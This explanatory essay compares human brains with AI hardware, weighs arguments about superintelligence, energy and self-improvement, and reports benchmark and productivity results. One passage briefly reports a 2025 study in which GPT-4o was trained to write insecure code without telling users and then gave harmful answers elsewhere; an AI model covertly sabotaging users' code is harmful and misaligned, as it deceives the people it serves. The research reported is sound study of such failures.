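The times measure different things. The first two cover years of research by many people, including the wait for faster computers, while AlphaGo Zero's three days came after its developers had already built one superhuman program. The human range for photograph recognition is based on only two people, who mislabelled about 12 and 5 per cent of the pictures.

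Progress in driving was slower. In 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars were stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. In 2025 Waymo researchers reported that the company's cars had covered 56.7 million miles without a driver and had about 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The study was Waymo's own, and it compared the cars with average drivers, not the best ones.

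Neither answer to the puzzle helps the gifted-human argument much. If the human range is narrow, gifted people are a poor guide to anything far outside it. If it is wide, they are a better guide, but then small differences between brains already make an enormous difference to ability, which makes Chollet's claim that improving the brain alone yields little harder to believe. Alexander also saw that a wide range would give people more time while AI crossed it, but would mean that intelligence had been easy to scale up through evolution.

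### Other reference classes

If gifted people are a poor reference class, another has to replace them, and people tend to choose the one that suits them, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". One person compares self-improving AI to the invention of agriculture, another to the origin of life, and a third to the panic over the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. He thinks the cases are compatible, because each is true and shows the returns on a different kind of investment in thinking.

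Comparing humans with other species suggests that a better brain can bring a huge gain in power, of a kind the weaker species could not foresee. Humans now decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. But that gap took millions of years and culture to produce, and most increases in brain size led to nothing similar; Neanderthals, for example, had large brains but went extinct.

**Firms** come closest to supporting Chollet. A large company can do many things that none of its employees could do alone, yet it doesn't take over the world. Yudkowsky notes that Intel spent about 17 per cent of its sales on research but did not try to get new chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers, though it could have hired them. Many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. If superhuman systems are like firms, they will be useful, and competitors and governments will be able to keep them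 in check. The comparison is weakest on speed and copying, since a firm can work only as fast as its staff think, and they can't copy what they know into each other's heads.

A technological lead between civilisations has often been decisive. In the 1530s fewer than 200 Spaniards under Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca empire, although local allies and an epidemic also helped them. Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone from 1517 who saw its design would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. These examples suggest that whoever is centuries ahead will have great power, but they don't show how quickly a machine could get that far ahead. Chollet would also point out that the Spaniards' advantage came from their society, since their brains were no better than the Incas'.

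**Earlier machines** are the only class designed by engineers. They have repeatedly passed the best humans at a task and kept improving. Yudkowsky cites Deep Rybka 3, a chess program with a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor, several hundred points above any human's. On this evidence, machine performance does not naturally stop at the human level. But the record also includes a blind spot in the Go program KataGo, and the tasks were narrow until recently. It therefore supports a forecast of superhuman performance with strange gaps better than a forecast of power over human affairs.

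A reference class can mislead even when it fits well, because its patterns may depend on something that is about to change. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Yudkowsky's example is the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at a constant speed, so he would not expect it to keep the same pace if the engineers ran on faster and faster chips.

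Detailed causal stories, however, make people overconfident. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each step. There are no past examples of machines far beyond the human level, so some reasoning about causes is unavoidable, starting with the physical differences between a brain and a computer.

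## How brains and engineered hardware differ

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky points out that even Einstein did not have a brain "100 times larger than a human brain, or 10,000 times faster". Engineers can build hardware that exceeds a brain by similar factors in some respects. But faster signals don't necessarily produce faster thought, because a brain and a chip do different things with each signal.

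### Physical measurements

Most of the brain figures in the table below come from two reviews. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gathers neuroscientists' estimates. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) compares the brain's capacity with the speed of human behaviour. Other brain figures come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists the advantages a digital mind would have.

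Nvidia's specifications describe the B200, an AI chip announced in 2024 and now common in data centres. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 language models reports how often the hardware failed during training, and the research institute Epoch AI ranked data centres by power in September 2026.

| | Brain | Source | Machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of operation | Neurons mostly fire 0.01 to 10 times a second; some can exceed 100 | Carlsmith | About 2 billion clock ticks a second | Bostrom |
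| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second | Bostrom | Up to 300 million metres a second, the speed of light | Bostrom |
| Elements | About 100 billion neurons, 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses | Carlsmith | 208 billion transistors on one chip | Nvidia |
| Power | 20 watts | Carlsmith | Up to 1,000 watts for one chip | Nvidia |
| Size | 1 to 2 kilograms, inside a skull | Carlsmith | 946 megawatts in the largest data centre, with no fixed limit | Epoch AI |
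| Memory | At most about 50 terabytes | Zheng and Meister | 180 gigabytes on one chip | Nvidia |
| Reliability | A release site in a synapse responds to between under 10 and over 90 per cent of spikes | Carlsmith | One unplanned stop every three hours among 16,384 chips | Meta |

Bostrom put a neuron's peak rate at about 200 spikes a second, which makes a processor ten million times faster.

Slow signals also limit how large a brain can be. If every part needs a reply from every other part within ten milliseconds, and signals travel at 120 metres a second, no two parts can be more than 60 centimetres apart. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which raises the limit to 1,000 kilometres. A machine could be as large as a country and still exchange signals as quickly as a brain does.

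Relative to its own speed, a data centre is much more loosely connected than a brain. A neuron that fires 100 times a second leaves ten milliseconds between spikes, which is long enough for a signal in a fast fibre to reach any part of the brain. A chip's clock ticks every half a billionth of a second, and light travels only 15 centimetres in that time. A signal between two chips 300 metres apart in a data centre takes about 3,000 ticks, so designers have to divide up the work so that distant chips rarely wait for each other.

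### One second in a brain and in a chip

We can see how Bostrom's ratio of ten million changes when we count the signals that cross a brain and a B200 in one second.

Neurons pass signals to each other at synapses. Carlsmith estimates that $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second, by multiplying 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses by an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. If a chip has 208 billion transistors and a tenth of them switch at each clock tick, then at 2 billion ticks a second it makes about $4 \times 10^{19}$ switches a second. That is at least 40,000 times the number of spikes through synapses.

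But one transistor switching does very little. In the simplest model of a synapse, a spike adds an amount called the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. A computer can imitate this with one addition, which takes many transistors. Nvidia rates the B200 at about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ low-precision additions and multiplications a second. By this measure, the chip leads the brain by a factor of between 4.5 and 450.

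The chip must also read the weights from memory before using them. The B200 can read 8 terabytes a second, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ one-byte weights. A brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it, so it doesn't need to fetch weights from a separate memory.

| Counted per second | Brain | Chip | Chip divided by brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary events | $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | 40,000 to 4 million |
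| Arithmetic | $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 4.5 to 450 |
| Weights brought to where they act | $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ | $8 \times 10^{12}$ | 0.008 to 0.8 |

The brain is ahead on the last count. Engineers reduce the problem by using each weight many times once the chip has fetched it. The B200 has to use each weight about 280 times per fetch to keep its arithmetic units busy, usually by processing many people's requests together. This is why one chip can handle many conversations at once but can't speed up any one of them by nearly as much.

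If a model uses 100 billion one-byte weights to produce each token, a single B200 can produce at most 80 tokens a second in one conversation, or one every 25 million clock cycles. Splitting the weights among eight chips raises the limit to 640, though the time the chips spend exchanging results reduces the gain. Another solution is to put memory next to the arithmetic, as the brain does. In 2024, the chip company Cerebras, which builds processors the size of a dinner plate on this principle, reported 969 tokens a second from the largest Llama 3.1 model.

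A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so 80 tokens a second is about 20 times as fast as a person giving a talk, and 969 is about 270 times as fast. These ratios are a better guide to the speed of today's machines than ten million is. They don't measure thinking speed either, because a model may need thousands of tokens for something a person sees at a glance, or only ten for a problem that takes a person an hour.

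The brain makes up for slow parts by using many of them at once. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that people recognise a picture in about half a second, while a neuron needs several milliseconds to respond. Recognition can therefore take only about a hundred steps in sequence, however many neurons work on each step. A conventional program in Feldman's day could run millions of steps in that time and still fail to recognise the picture.

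### How much computation matches a brain

Carlsmith asked how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

- The mechanistic method counts what happens in the brain. He multiplied the spikes through synapses by 1 to 100 operations each, allowed for the neurons' decisions to fire and for learning, and arrived at $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$.
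- The functional method takes a part of the brain that a computer can already imitate and scales it up. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes a billion calculations a second, which gave $10^{14}$ for the whole brain.
- The limit method starts from energy. By Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information at body temperature costs at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second.
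- The communication method compares how much traffic the brain and computers carry between their parts. The research group AI Impacts got $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ this way, but Carlsmith did not check its work in detail.

He concluded that $10^{15}$ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than $10^{21}$. He gave most weight to the mechanistic method and stressed that none of the evidence is conclusive.

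Several older estimates, including Bostrom's 1998 figure of $10^{17}$, were higher because they were based on neurons firing about 100 times a second on average. The brain's limited energy supply makes that rate very unlikely. According to a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that Carlsmith relies on, an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

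The uncertainty about what each spike does is harder to reduce. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on an old microprocessor that engineers fully understand. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information. If these methods can't explain a simple chip, they may also miss something in the brain.

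One possible difference is how much computation a single neuron does. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex would fire, given the same inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough, so most of the complexity came from that receptor.

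Carlsmith, who saw an earlier version of this work, estimated that running this and similar networks takes between ten million and ten billion operations a second per cell. For 100 billion neurons, that makes $10^{18}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second, well above his main range. But these figures are for one kind of network, and another kind may need less. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with a model that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the original network had millions. Both teams were imitating a simulation, and nobody knows how closely it resembles a living neuron.

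Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still publishes Carlsmith's 2020 estimate, with a note that some of its content may be outdated. In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform $10^{14}$ operations a second, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure. One B200 now exceeds his central figure, and about 22 of them reach the top of his main range, as long as memory can supply data fast enough.

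Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. So even an accurate estimate for the brain wouldn't establish the minimum needed for intelligence. It also wouldn't show how to create the software, and a neural network would have to be trained as well.

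### Ten bits a second

The brain's output is tiny compared with this activity. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In Twenty Questions, 20 good questions can pick out one of about a million things, so a player who takes a few seconds to choose one of them is working at 10 bits a second or less.

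A fast typist gives a more exact figure:

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

An English character carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it easy to guess. Finger speed doesn't set the limit on how fast people process information. In blindfold Rubik's Cube contests, players study the cube and then solve it without looking. A record holder memorized one of roughly $2^{65}$ arrangements in about 5.5 seconds, or just under 12 bits a second.

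The figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate. In Zheng and Meister's table, memorising binary digits runs at 5 bits a second and playing the video game *StarCraft* at 10, but speech runs at 39 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) had already measured a related capacity, the ability to select what to attend to, at 3 to 4 bits a second. All of these rates are far below the roughly one billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can send.

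What counts as a bit depends on the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a little harder does not. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, calls the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but objects that it leaves out unconscious ones such as walking, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Including unconscious tasks could give much higher rates.

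Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints that can each take ten positions and are recorded ten times a second. The calculation treats every joint as independent and unpredictable, which is like treating typed English as random letters. A knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent. Sauerbrei's objection is sound, but 465 bits a second is too high for those joints at that precision.

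More basically, 10 bits a second is not the speed of thought, because it measures how fast people settle on one outcome among many and leaves out the work behind the choice. A chess player who spends five minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than 0.02 bits a second, though she may be thinking hard the whole time.

Zheng and Meister also apply the figure to memory. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. They conclude that the brain's synapses could hold about 10,000 times as much information as they need to. They answer the objection that people also learn unconsciously by citing an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to the stripes, but the range of angles they had to learn amounts to only about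 2 bits. The experiment shows that one kind of unconscious learning carries little information, but it doesn't establish this for balance, voices or faces, so the 4-gigabyte limit is less secure than it looks.

A language model writing 80 tokens a second produces about 320 bits a second by the measure used for the typist, some 30 times the typist's rate. This assumes four characters per token and one bit per character. Brains and models differ more in how many things they can do at once. Zheng and Meister describe central thought as strictly serial, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and called the reason they can't "a deep mystery". A company can get 1,000 parallel lines of thought from a model by running 1,000 copies.

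Zheng and Meister also predict that machines will excel at every task humans now perform, because computing power doubles every two years. That doesn't follow from the low human bit rate. Cheap computers have exceeded 10 bits a second for decades without being able to write a good essay. The low rate is better evidence of how slowly people pass on what they know. At 39 bits a second, the rate for speech, sending one terabyte would take about 6,500 years. A fast data-centre connection of 400 gigabits a second does it in 20 seconds.

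### Copying, pausing, editing and sharing

Some differences between brains and software are unrelated to speed. Kaj Sotala listed them in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), and Bostrom gave a similar list two years later. Both were writing about hypothetical systems, but we can now check many of the differences they listed against real systems.

A trained model can be copied exactly, because it is a file of numbers that any number of computers can run. Each child, by contrast, has to learn from the beginning, and MIRI counts this among the reasons not to infer what machines can do from the record of human science. Copies of a model may still behave differently. In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab put the same question to the same model 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different answers because the arithmetic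 changed slightly with the number of other requests being processed. Copies also share every flaw, so a thousand copies of a Go program can all fall for the same trick. This similarity matters if new ideas depend on people trying different things, as the collective-brain theory says.

Engineers can also **pause** an AI system. They save the state of a training run periodically and restart from there after a fault, and a model can resume a conversation after a year exactly where it stopped. Nothing comparable is possible with a person. However, a paused model's knowledge goes out of date unless somebody supplies newer information or trains it again.

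**Editing** is where current systems fall furthest short of what Sotala and Bostrom imagined. Anyone with a model's file can change the numbers in it, but few people know which ones to change. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such methods the next year and found that the edited models often failed to adjust related facts. For example, a model edited to place the tower in Rome should no longer place it in the same city as the Louvre.

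Removing knowledge is also difficult. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had been made to "forget" certain facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the rest. Changes can also spread much further than intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user. It then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. A surgeon who tried to remove one bad habit from a brain would face a similar problem but, unlike an engineer, would have no backup to restore.

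**Sharing what one copy of a model has learned** works well during training. Thousands of chips each run a copy on different text, and after every step they combine the resulting changes to the model, so each copy learns from what all the others have read. This mostly stops after training, when copies working on a task usually send each other text, as people do, though much faster.

Models can pass on traits through text that doesn't appear to contain them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model developed the same preference. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so there seems to be no common code that lets any model load another's skills. When two systems have different designs, the usual way to transfer a skill is still to train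 one on examples produced by the other.

**Adding hardware** is the advantage that matters most for self-improvement. Yudkowsky argues that humans made all their gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make itself larger and faster. With more chips, a company can run more copies of a model, run each one faster, or let it reason for longer, but the model keeps the same number of weights. To get a larger model, developers have to train a new one, which takes weeks or months, and the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study implies that each doubling in size brings a smaller gain than the last.

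### Learning at work and surviving damage

Brains keep some advantages in learning. A nurse's synapses change while she works, so she still has on Tuesday what she learned on Monday. In most AI products of 2025 and 2026, use doesn't change the weights. Developers compensate by letting a model keep notes and read them later, which helps it remember facts and instructions more than acquire skills. If they keep training a network on new material alone, it tends to lose what it learned before. Psychologists called this catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and developers still have to mix old material with new to prevent it. A person who learns Italian may confuse it with her Spanish for a while, but she doesn't lose unrelated skills such as driving.

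Brains can also keep working when parts of them fail. People lose neurons throughout their lives, and some children who have had half the brain removed to stop severe epilepsy grow up able to talk and hold a job. But Zheng and Meister note that a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field, and they see little evidence that the brain keeps spare copies of its neurons.

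Artificial networks can be both tougher and more fragile than brains. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh deleted half the weights of very large language models with little effect on their performance. The next year Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that deleting a single well-chosen weight, out of billions, could leave a model unable to write sensible text. Restoring the weights from a backup takes seconds, so this kind of damage matters much less for an AI system than for a person.

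Chips hardly ever make arithmetic mistakes, but large clusters of them often stop. Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. That is about one interruption for every six years of a single chip's work, but there were 16,384 chips, and a fault in one could hold up all the others. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the time went to useful training. Many spikes that reach a synapse have no effect, and the brain has evolved to work with such unreliable parts. Engineers instead use very reliable parts and a system that restarts when one breaks.

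### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

The strongest argument on the brain's side is that it needs only 20 watts. Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, in *The Energy Challenges of Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), argue that this makes superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their argument has three steps:

1. Computers use many orders of magnitude more energy than a brain to do the same work. Detailed computer simulations of brain tissue suggest how much.
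2. Human achievements come from large populations, so a superintelligence would have to outdo many brains together.
3. The product of these two factors is more power than an industrialised country has available.

They limit the conclusion to current kinds of computer and accept that hardware modelled on the brain might escape it.

We can test the energy gap against current chips by comparing energy per operation. An Nvidia server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At full speed, each operation uses about 0.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Dividing the brain's 20 watts by Carlsmith's number of spikes through synapses per second gives between 0.02 and 2 picojoules for each spike through a synapse, a range that includes the chip's figure. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a measurement in blowflies of 0.05 picojoules per bit of visual information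 and says this is much more efficient than modern computers. That comparison is out of date, at least for arithmetic. The chip and blowfly figures are both many millions of times above Landauer's limit for erasing a bit, so physics leaves plenty of room for improvement.

By common engineering estimates, fetching one byte from a chip's main memory takes around 30 picojoules, so if the chip uses a weight only once, that use takes far more energy than sending a spike through a synapse. The brain's energy advantage, like its advantage in the number of signals, comes from keeping memory and processing in the same place.

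How much power a machine would need then depends almost entirely on how much computation matches a brain:

| Operations a second to match one brain | Power for one | Power for a million |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 4 watts | 4 megawatts |
| $10^{15}$ | 400 watts | 400 megawatts |
| $10^{17}$ | 40 kilowatts | 40 gigawatts |
| $10^{21}$ | 400 megawatts | 400 terawatts |

These figures assume the chips run at their rated speed. In practice they often run at less than half that speed, so the power could easily be two or three times higher. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, and the whole world about 3,500. Stiefel and Coggan are therefore right if a machine has to reproduce the brain in fine detail, as in the bottom row. At Carlsmith's central estimate of $10^{15}$, their conclusion is wrong by a wide margin, because a million brains' worth of computation would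 take less than half the power of the largest existing data centre.

A machine doesn't have to reproduce the brain's biology to be intelligent. An aeroplane flies without simulating a bird's muscles and feathers molecule by molecule, which would take an enormous amount of computing. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence also only has to far exceed the best individual humans, not replace a population, though replacing a population would matter to someone who, like Chollet, thinks the relevant intelligence belongs to a civilisation.

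Measuring the energy that working systems use avoids the question of which computer matches a brain. In August 2025 Google reported that it had measured the median text request to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling. A human brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds, less time than most people would need to write the answer. A model that works for an hour on a programming task uses far more than the median request.

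It also leaves out training. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model for 30.8 million chip-hours at up to 700 watts per chip, so the chips used up to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours. That would power some 6,000 human brains from birth to age 20. Spread over a million copies of the model, though, it comes to about 22 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in about a month and a half.

Efficiency is still improving, but not quickly enough to make energy irrelevant. Operations per joule rose about fivefold at the same precision between Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 and the B200. If Carlsmith's central estimate is too low by a factor of 100, a machine that matched the brain would still use about 400 times as much power after another fivefold gain. Such a machine would be expensive to run, but a company that could afford a 946-megawatt data centre could power more than 20,000 of them with today's chips.

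## What AI systems at work show about ability and surroundings

Computer engineers have a formula for how much it helps to speed up one step of a process, such as the conveyor belt in Chollet's factory. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who had designed computers at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. Engineers now call the result Amdahl's law:

$$S = \frac{1}{f + \dfrac{1-f}{s}}$$

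Here $f$ is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, $s$ is how many times faster the rest becomes, and $S$ is how many times faster the whole job gets.

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with 98 spent thinking and 2 spent waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the 98 weeks shrink to about 16 hours, but the experiments still take two weeks, so the project runs about 48 times faster. Doubling thinking speed from there would raise that figure only to 49, while halving the wait instead would raise it to 91.

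| Share of the time that nobody can shorten | Speed-up if the rest is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2 per cent | 48 | 50 |
| 10 per cent | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 2 |
| 95 per cent | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their computers. By Amdahl's law, that means faster thinking can't shorten just under 2 per cent of the time the work originally took. Chollet had written that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". For that to be true, thinking would have to take up very little of the researchers' time.

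Neither of them measured the share, and Yudkowsky's figures show how hard it is to estimate. He also guessed that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up the field by at most a factor of 5. A gain close to 5 would mean that computing takes about 80 per cent of the time, while his other guess leaves it less than 2 per cent. These two figures are consistent only if researchers change their plans. Amdahl's law describes a fixed job, but people can often redesign a job around whatever is scarce, and Yudkowsky expects the sped-up researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

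The law also deals with faster thinking, not better thinking. Better thinking can reduce the waiting time too, because a good chemist may need three experiments where a mediocre one needs ten.

### Three accounts of the limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed five things that limit the value of extra intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace.
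- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and habits slow down even good ideas.
- **Physical laws.** No signal travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later. He predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Under Amdahl's law, that tenfold speed-up means about a tenth of the work can't be sped up.

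Better drugs might loosen such a limit in clinical trials, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, so it could get through the same regulations sooner. But a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless somebody finds an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome. How far intelligence can get around Amodei's limits probably varies a lot between diseases, so his single figure for all of biology is a rough guess.

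Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool and think people can keep control by limiting what it may do.

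This is a good reason not to infer power from a test score. But an AI system can also gain power when a company gives it passwords, a budget and permission to act, and a company whose competitors have done this has a reason to do the same. The historical comparison is also limited, because it shows that power can grow a great deal while brains stay the same, but not what would happen if brains improved too.

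They also argue that few real tasks resemble chess, where machines are far better than people. In a passage quoted on Noah Smith's economics blog, Noahpinion, they say many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error from chance that no forecaster can remove. For example, they think trained people are already close to that limit at predicting elections.

Such limits exist, but people can mistake the limits of their methods for the limits of the subject. By 2019 a five-day weather forecast was about as accurate as a one-day forecast had been in 1980, although the weather was no less chaotic. Chaos does make each further gain harder. If forecast errors double every two days, measuring today's weather twice as accurately extends the forecast by only two days. But prediction is only one way to deal with the world, and people who can't forecast a storm may still be able to build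 a roof that withstands it.

The philosopher David Thorstad concentrates on growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, allows for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that they would then improve themselves through many rounds at an accelerating rate, and gives examples of rapid growth that ran into trouble:

- American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s.
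- Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and companies kept chips improving only by spending far more on research.
- In 1960 a well-known model of population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The true figure is a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad adds that the pattern seen in chess programs, where exponentially faster computers brought only steady gains, also holds for Go and weather prediction.

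Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale chosen to measure it, as with IQ. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points to 100 to 1. So if a program's rating rises at a steady rate, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

The chip example is stronger, but it can support either side. Each researcher achieved less, yet progress continued because there were more researchers and more money. If AI can supply the extra researchers, falling productivity need not slow progress. That part of Thorstad's case depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the problems get harder, which we can't tell from falling productivity alone.

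### One model in two harnesses

A language model by itself only turns text into text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a way to act. Engineers can replace the harness without changing the model, so they can put the same model in different surroundings. Chollet could only imagine doing this with a brain, in his octopus thought experiment.

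ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test of this kind from September 2026, using the unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own methods to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long.

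| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both runs use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

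OpenAI had looked into the reason two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the settings it recommends, but ARC Prize's results with Astra support the same conclusion.

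These results support Chollet's view that ability depends on a system's surroundings, but not his view that improving the brain alone yields little. In the Standard harness, Sol officially scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which are scores from different harnesses. Astra also scored higher in the worse harness than Sol did in the better one. Those two scores come from different sets of games, but Sol did better on the public set than in its official test, so the comparison probably favours Sol.

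A good harness might help weaker models more than this suggests. Strands Agents, which develops such software, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16. Because the claim is about the company's own product, independent testers would need to repeat the result on the same games.

It is also unclear whether a harness belongs to the brain or to its surroundings. For a person, remembering recent thoughts is part of having a brain. Playing in the Standard harness is a little like having amnesia and a notebook, so the move to the adapter could count as improving either the brain or its surroundings. Either way, OpenAI fixed this bottleneck by changing two settings, while the surroundings described in Chollet's essay took civilisation thousands of years to build.

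Astra also learned the games efficiently. Using the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public, had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. But the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

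### Programmers with AI tools

Work in a company has more steps than a game, and people still do some of them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They compared what each person produced after adopting an AI tool with what a similarly active person produced after the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

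The tools came in three generations. The first completed a line as the programmer typed, the second edited code while the programmer watched, and the third worked alone on a whole task. Together they raised output by these amounts:

| Stage | Output with all three tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
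| Changes submitted for review ("pull requests") | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished versions released | 1.3 times |

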